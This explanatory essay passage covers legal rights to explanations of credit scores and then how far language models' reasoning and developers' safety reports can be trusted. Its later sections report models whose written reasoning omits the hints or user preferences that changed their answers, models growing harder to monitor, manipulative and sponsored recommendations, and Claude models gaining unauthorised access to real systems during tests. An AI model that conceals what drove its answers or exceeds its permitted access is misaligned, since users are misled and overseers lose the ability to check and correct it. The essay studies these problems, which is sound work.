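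The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, ruled that people have a right to the logic behind a credit score only if the score played a decisive part in a specific decision that seriously affected them. In that case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. A poor score could have led the company to refuse him payment by invoice or instalments, but the lower court never established whether this had happened. The credit agency questioned whether it was enough that the score might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision, and the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that it was not.

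This limit is defensible because agencies score many people, and explaining scores that have harmed nobody would cost money and help few. People can still ask to see their data. But anyone who wants an explanation must now establish how a lender used the score, which the lender knows much better than they do.

German courts have divided the burden of proof differently:

- LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), from a regional court, presumes that a company that pays for a score relies on it heavily, unless someone proves otherwise. The court nevertheless let the agency keep the weights secret.
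- In OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), a higher court refused to prohibit scoring where the claimant had not shown a decision that rested mainly on the score.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered four cases on 21 October 2026 brought by people who wanted Schufa to explain more. It overturned the earlier judgments, and the court in Dresden must hear all four cases again (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). The press disagreed about who had won. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, presented the ruling as a victory for the data collectors. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, agreed that Schufa owes no further information for now, but emphasised that the court had strengthened consumers' position on proof. Both can be right, since easier proof will help the claimants only if they win in Dresden.

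Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports a March 2026 ruling that a company may reject a request for data made solely to seek compensation. This shouldn't affect Alice, who wants to understand or contest a refusal, although a company could now raise it as another objection. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further request for a preliminary ruling from the EU court on credit scoring, so more rulings are likely.

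### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that covers some of what the GDPR doesn't. Article 86 applies to high-risk systems, which include most systems for judging a person's creditworthiness. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This includes decisions that a human makes with the system's help, so Alice could still ask the bank for an explanation if a loan officer used the score to decide. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

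Article 13 requires the builder of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as its accuracy and known risks. The builder owes this information to the bank, not to Alice, but she benefits indirectly because a bank that bought its model needs it to explain the model to her.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Article 13, to as late as December 2027. The date in force is therefore worth checking before relying on either article. The GDPR applies regardless of these dates.

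### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific, principal reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. Unlike the GDPR, the rule applies whether a person or a computer made the decision.

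According to the official commentary on the rule, listing more than four reasons in these notices is unlikely to help, and the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining it further.

The commentary also lets the lender pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of either all applicants or those who only just passed. The choice of group changes the main reason for Alice. Compared with all of last year's applicants, she lost the most points for her income. Suppose those who just passed average €3,000 in income, four years in the job and 0.8 missed payments, which gives exactly 60 points. Compared with them, Alice loses 4 points for income, 3 for missed payments and 6 for her short time in the job, which becomes the main reason. The bank could list all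 three inputs, but if it used dozens, the choice of group could determine which reasons she sees.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in guidance that a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the nearest standard reason on Regulation B's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one. The Bureau could withdraw this guidance, but the duty to give specific, principal reasons comes from the regulation and would remain.

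### What legal experts thought of standard explanations

The law requires lenders to give explanations but mostly lets them choose the method. State and colleagues tested whether the usual methods would satisfy lawyers. They contacted about thirty GDPR experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

The experts considered a bank that had refused customers credit based on a random forest's output. Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from the program LORE, one for refusal and one for approval.

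The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The chart of the whole model did worst, because it showed nothing about the customer's own case. Opinions on the other three varied, and several experts wanted plain text to replace or accompany the charts. Whether the model's refusal of the customer was correct made little difference.

The counterfactuals are the most interesting case because the EU court had suggested something similar. The experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair, though a small majority thought they would help a customer contest it. One wrote that the explanation seemed "great to make a customer happy" but didn't help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Only six experts saw the counterfactuals, so the majority could easily have gone the other way.

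The study seems to contradict itself about conflicts of interest. In the questionnaire, the experts reported no conflict between the bank and its customers. In the interviews, one expert saw "conflicts in many dimensions", while others saw none. One described the customer as the weaker party, and another called the intellectual property argument "very instrumental". In their discussion, the researchers treat balancing the interests of the bank and its customers as one of two central trade-offs.

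Much of this is due to the study's design. The questionnaire asked the experts to answer as the bank's legal consultant and to rate the statement that the explanation posed no conflict with the bank's interests and rights. Their agreement shows that they saw little danger to the bank, but it doesn't show that the bank and its customers want the same thing. In the interviews, the experts could also give their own views. The scenario also removed the most obvious source of conflict by assuming that the bank explained itself voluntarily and truthfully.

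People playing the bank's lawyer answered that customers could hardly use the explanations and that sending them posed no threat to the bank.

### Useful to the customer or safe for the company

One can read the European rulings as a clear gain for users. A company must describe what its system actually did, in words an ordinary person can follow, so that she can contest the result. It can't use the system's complexity as an excuse or declare everything a secret. The Austrian authority's decision shows that these requirements have practical effect, since the authority read a typical explanation closely and rejected it as empty. Even a short list of reasons can reveal that a lender has used someone else's debts to assess an applicant.

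On a more sceptical reading, the law encourages companies to write the shortest explanation that will survive a complaint. The company writes the first version, and usually nobody examines it unless the customer objects. To object, she has to notice that something is missing, show that an automated score decided her case, and perhaps wait years. American lenders can meet their duty with a few phrases that don't tell her what to change. Even a company acting in good faith might send a short, cautious letter, because a careful lawyer would recommend one.

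A persistent customer can eventually obtain what the first reading describes, but most people probably receive what the second describes. The gap between them depends heavily on enforcement. If an authority regularly compared a sample of refusal letters with the models, a company could no longer rely on customers giving up. The economic arguments against full explanation wouldn't apply to these checks, because they would be confidential.

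The hardest problem is still that providers can choose what to explain. In the earlier example, a woman would have got her loan if she had been a man, but the bank told her only about her job and income. If the model used her gender, changing it is the kind of variation the EU court had in mind. But the court did not say which variations a company must report, so a bank could argue that it had met its duty by mentioning only her job and income.

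## Language models: what chatbots and their developers explain

Suppose Alice gives up on her bank and asks a chatbot which lender to try. It recommends one, and when she asks why, it produces a fluent answer. She can ask follow-up questions, which she couldn't do with the bank's letter. But the same product generates both the recommendation and the reasons for it. Its developer, the explanation provider here, trained it partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people can rate an explanation highly without knowing whether it is faithful.

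### From computation to explanation

People who talk about a chatbot's "reasoning" may mean any of four things:

- The internal computation is the arithmetic that turns the conversation so far into the next piece of text. It involves billions of numbers, and nobody can read it directly.
- The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that many models generate before they answer. The model uses this text as input for what it writes next, so it can keep intermediate results there, much as a person uses scrap paper.
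- The summary is a shorter version of the written reasoning, which a model usually writes for display to users.
- The explanation on request is new text that the model generates when someone asks why it gave an answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe how a model's written reasoning can differ from the computation behind its answer. The model may reach an answer first and then generate plausible reasons for it. Or it may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, even though the text does not describe that computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept generating reasoning long after they had reached an answer, and evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. If so, reasoning about a difficult calculation deserves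 more trust than reasoning about a question the model could answer without it.

A summary of a chatbot's reasoning can leave out the step that mattered, and a reader who can't see the full reasoning won't know. When a user asks a chatbot to explain an answer, the result is a post-hoc explanation, like a SHAP chart. SHAP at least follows a fixed formula, whereas a chatbot can write anything that fits the conversation.

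### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

The best-known test comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so users can't take length as a sign that reasoning is faithful.

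Anthropic's model did worse than its competitor's, which makes the result easier to believe than a flattering one would be. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The share was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people.

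The measurements are too imprecise to show that models have become more honest since 2025. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The results also depend on the kind of hint. Young describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer "yes" again when asked the reverse, and argue fluently both times. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Models trained to reason in writing did better than others on such tests, but their reasoning was still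 not always faithful.

### Answers that fit the user

A model trained on people's ratings of its answers may learn to give answers they already agree with. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning shows this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model's input contains evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without that evidence.

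They multiplied two rates to find how often models adapted an answer without recording it:

unrecorded adaptation = *f* × (1 − *r*),

where *f* is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and *r* is the share of those answers whose reasoning states an intention to do so. If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this for 40% of them, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers fit the user's views without any record of why. In the experiment, *f* was between 43% and 58%, depending on how the model received the evidence.

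All 15 open-weight models recorded the adaptation less often when the preference came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The models also recorded the adaptation less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when they received a plain description of it.

If Alice tells a chatbot that she distrusts big banks, she can guess why it recommends a small lender. If an assistant infers her distrust from her emails, she needs the explanation more but is less likely to get it. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this difference between stated and inferred preferences for seven of the 15 models, though in some cases mainly because their answers disclosed less about stated preferences.

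The exact rates depend on which language model judges the reasoning. Gema and colleagues used one model as the judge. A second judge found more recorded adaptation in every model they tested, but it reproduced the main findings.

### What a model can explain about itself

Explanations that models give on request have done better in recent tests than the hint experiments might suggest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has heart disease and explains why. An observer then has to guess what the model will say about a second patient, who is almost the same but older. If age affected the model's answer, a faithful explanation should help the observer guess correctly.

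The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from medicine, business and ethics. Five other language models acted as observers. The measure of faithfulness was

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers are right 70% of the time without an explanation and 76% with one, their error rate falls from 30% to 24%. The explanation has removed a fifth of the errors, so the score is 20%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so even the best explanations left about two thirds of the errors.

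Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers. These explanations helped the observers less, even when they came from a stronger model. A model therefore seems to have some information about itself that other models lack. This is a reason to have systems explain themselves, even though an external explainer may be more impartial.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

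That example, which suggests a hidden bias, wasn't typical. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead when the second person had a different education. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. But no one stood to gain from any of these answers, so the experiment can't show how faithful an explanation would be if the developer preferred a particular answer.

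*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested a kind of explanation closer to Alice's letter. Models had to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, and then classify the edited version. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no such clear trend among the leading commercial models, so size may help mainly among smaller models. An edit that works is only one of many possible edits, so a chatbot's true counterfactual can be as selective as a bank's.

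### Who gets to read the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary written by the model. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* attributes the decision to user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring, and acknowledges that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages. In 2025 Anthropic and Google replaced the raw reasoning they had been showing with summaries. People who run open-weight models themselves can still read all of the raw reasoning.

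The three reasons serve different people. A summary spares users from reading pages of false starts. Competitive advantage serves the company, although the threat is real. A rival can train its model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), and written reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the working as well as the answer. Banks have a similar worry about their credit models, but distillation is a more established problem. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's account of how it detects such attacks.

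Monitoring, one of the three reasons, reverses the usual argument for openness, because showing users the raw reasoning may make it less informative for everyone, including the company's own safety staff. The company has to make sure that the reasoning it shows doesn't embarrass it or offend anyone, and if it trains the model to write presentable reasoning, the model may learn to leave things out. Davies and Bearman add that raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits.

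In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The gap could also arise because answers are short and because a keyword can appear in the reasoning without any statement that the hint mattered. Either way, users who read only the answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint. A good summary could restore that information, but only people with access to the raw reasoning can check whether it does.

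Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies, access to the raw reasoning and relevant details of how a model is built. This resembles the solution for trade secrets in credit scoring, where a regulator sees more than the customer. Several developers have already shared the raw reasoning of internal models under agreed terms, in a pilot study by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access for specific purposes.

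Access to models' reasoning would be less useful if models did more of their work without writing it down, and this seems to be happening. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models, and that the model could do far more tasks without any written reasoning. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still found the reasoning readable and informative. Anthropic still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models.

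These are the developers' own measurements, and each company defines and tests faithfulness differently. Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of disclosure, about access, readability, faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour monitoring detects, and how much the reasoning contributes to that detection. No company had published all five, although each was published by at least one. None reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

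### When somebody pays for the recommendation

Alice asked the chatbot for a lender because she wanted impartial advice. If the lender it named had paid for the recommendation, the chatbot could still answer her "why?" truthfully by citing the low fees and quick decisions and leaving out the payment. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when everything disclosed is true. Greene and colleagues imagined advertisements beside an explanation, but a chatbot's explanation can itself be an advertisement.

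Whether the model could disclose the payment depends on how the sponsor's influence reached it. If the company running the chatbot puts an instruction to favour the lender into the model's input, the model could report that instruction, unless another instruction forbids it. But such an instruction resembles the hints in Anthropic's and Young's experiments, whose results suggest that one can't rely on a model to mention it unprompted. If the company instead trained the model to favour the lender, there may be no text for it to report, and it might list the lender's merits with apparent sincerity.

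In a 2024 experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues, 179 people used a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the practice, they found it manipulative and intrusive. A company that measured only satisfaction would therefore have a reason not to label advertisements, at least until its users found out.

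Zinke-Wehlmann's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* reviews 28 studies of chatbots and manipulative design. In one, people found a news chatbot more trustworthy and persuasive than equivalent static articles, and were more likely to accept a biased account from it. The review also describes a benchmark that tests models for six manipulative patterns, including "brand bias". Some studies found manipulative behaviour that no designer had asked for. For example, models given neutral requests to build a website included at least one deceptive design element every time. A biased recommendation therefore does not prove that anyone paid for it. Because Zinke-Wehlmann selected and classified the studies alone, the review is more reliable as evidence that these effects can occur than as a measure of how common they are.

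In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model recommends. The label lets Alice see who paid for the advertisement under her answer, but she can't check whether advertising influenced the answer itself. An outsider could check this by comparing many answers about lenders that advertise with answers about similar lenders that don't, much as Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's notices by buying advertisements.

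### Developers as explainers of their own models

Developers also explain their models to the public in launch announcements and long safety reports. These explanations affect more people than any single chatbot answer does, and developers have more at stake in them.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra called it "our most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows its users' and developers' intentions. In a test of whether models stay within their assigned task, it exceeded its limits in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for an earlier model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI's separate safety overview reported that the company had become less able to monitor the model's reasoning. A model can behave better and still be harder to check, but someone deciding whether to rely on Astra would want both facts together, because weaker monitoring affects how confident anyone can be about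 the model's behaviour. To OpenAI's credit, it published the unfavourable result voluntarily, and Davies and Bearman note that the result attracted considerable scrutiny.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence that the model had bad goals. The company later retreated from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better.

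The letter resembles the carmaker's explanation that blames a crash on outside circumstances. The misconfiguration was a real cause, since the models couldn't have reached anyone without it, but it was also the cause that reflected least on Anthropic's product.

The same episode shows how an outsider can improve an explanation before reading it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three incidents. It discovered that it had missed some relevant records only when assembling material for METR, and those records revealed a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

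### An outside review of a safety report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It lists the claims this conclusion depends on, gives a rough likelihood for many of them and has a section on limitations. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. The report contains facts that don't flatter the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out several, including that training had exposed models' written reasoning to "grading pressure", which could make it less candid.

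METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developer didn't intend. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version, which contains examples omitted from the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

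Even if everyone agrees that the risk is low, the reason matters because it determines how long the reassurance lasts. If good safeguards keep the risk low, a more capable model with the same safeguards might be safe too, but if the risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the next model could change that. Someone who reads only the public report could correctly conclude that the risk is low now and still be wrong about what to expect from the next model.

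The public can't check METR's judgement about the withheld examples either. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but didn't alter its conclusions. Anthropic allowed this critical review to appear, but readers can't tell from a published review whether a company with a veto has blocked others.

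Two further reviews, both by METR, concern the risk that AI speeds up research and development, including research on AI. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to internal data when it reviewed the August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could again remove confidential information, but this time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

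In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that even good reviews of this kind aren't enough. She thinks companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly. She wants outside evaluators to investigate important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then disagree with the evaluators, and companies would find it harder to benefit from hiring friendly evaluators. She accepts that some secrets must be left out, so readers would still have to trust that the evaluators aren't lying, but would depend less on their judgement.
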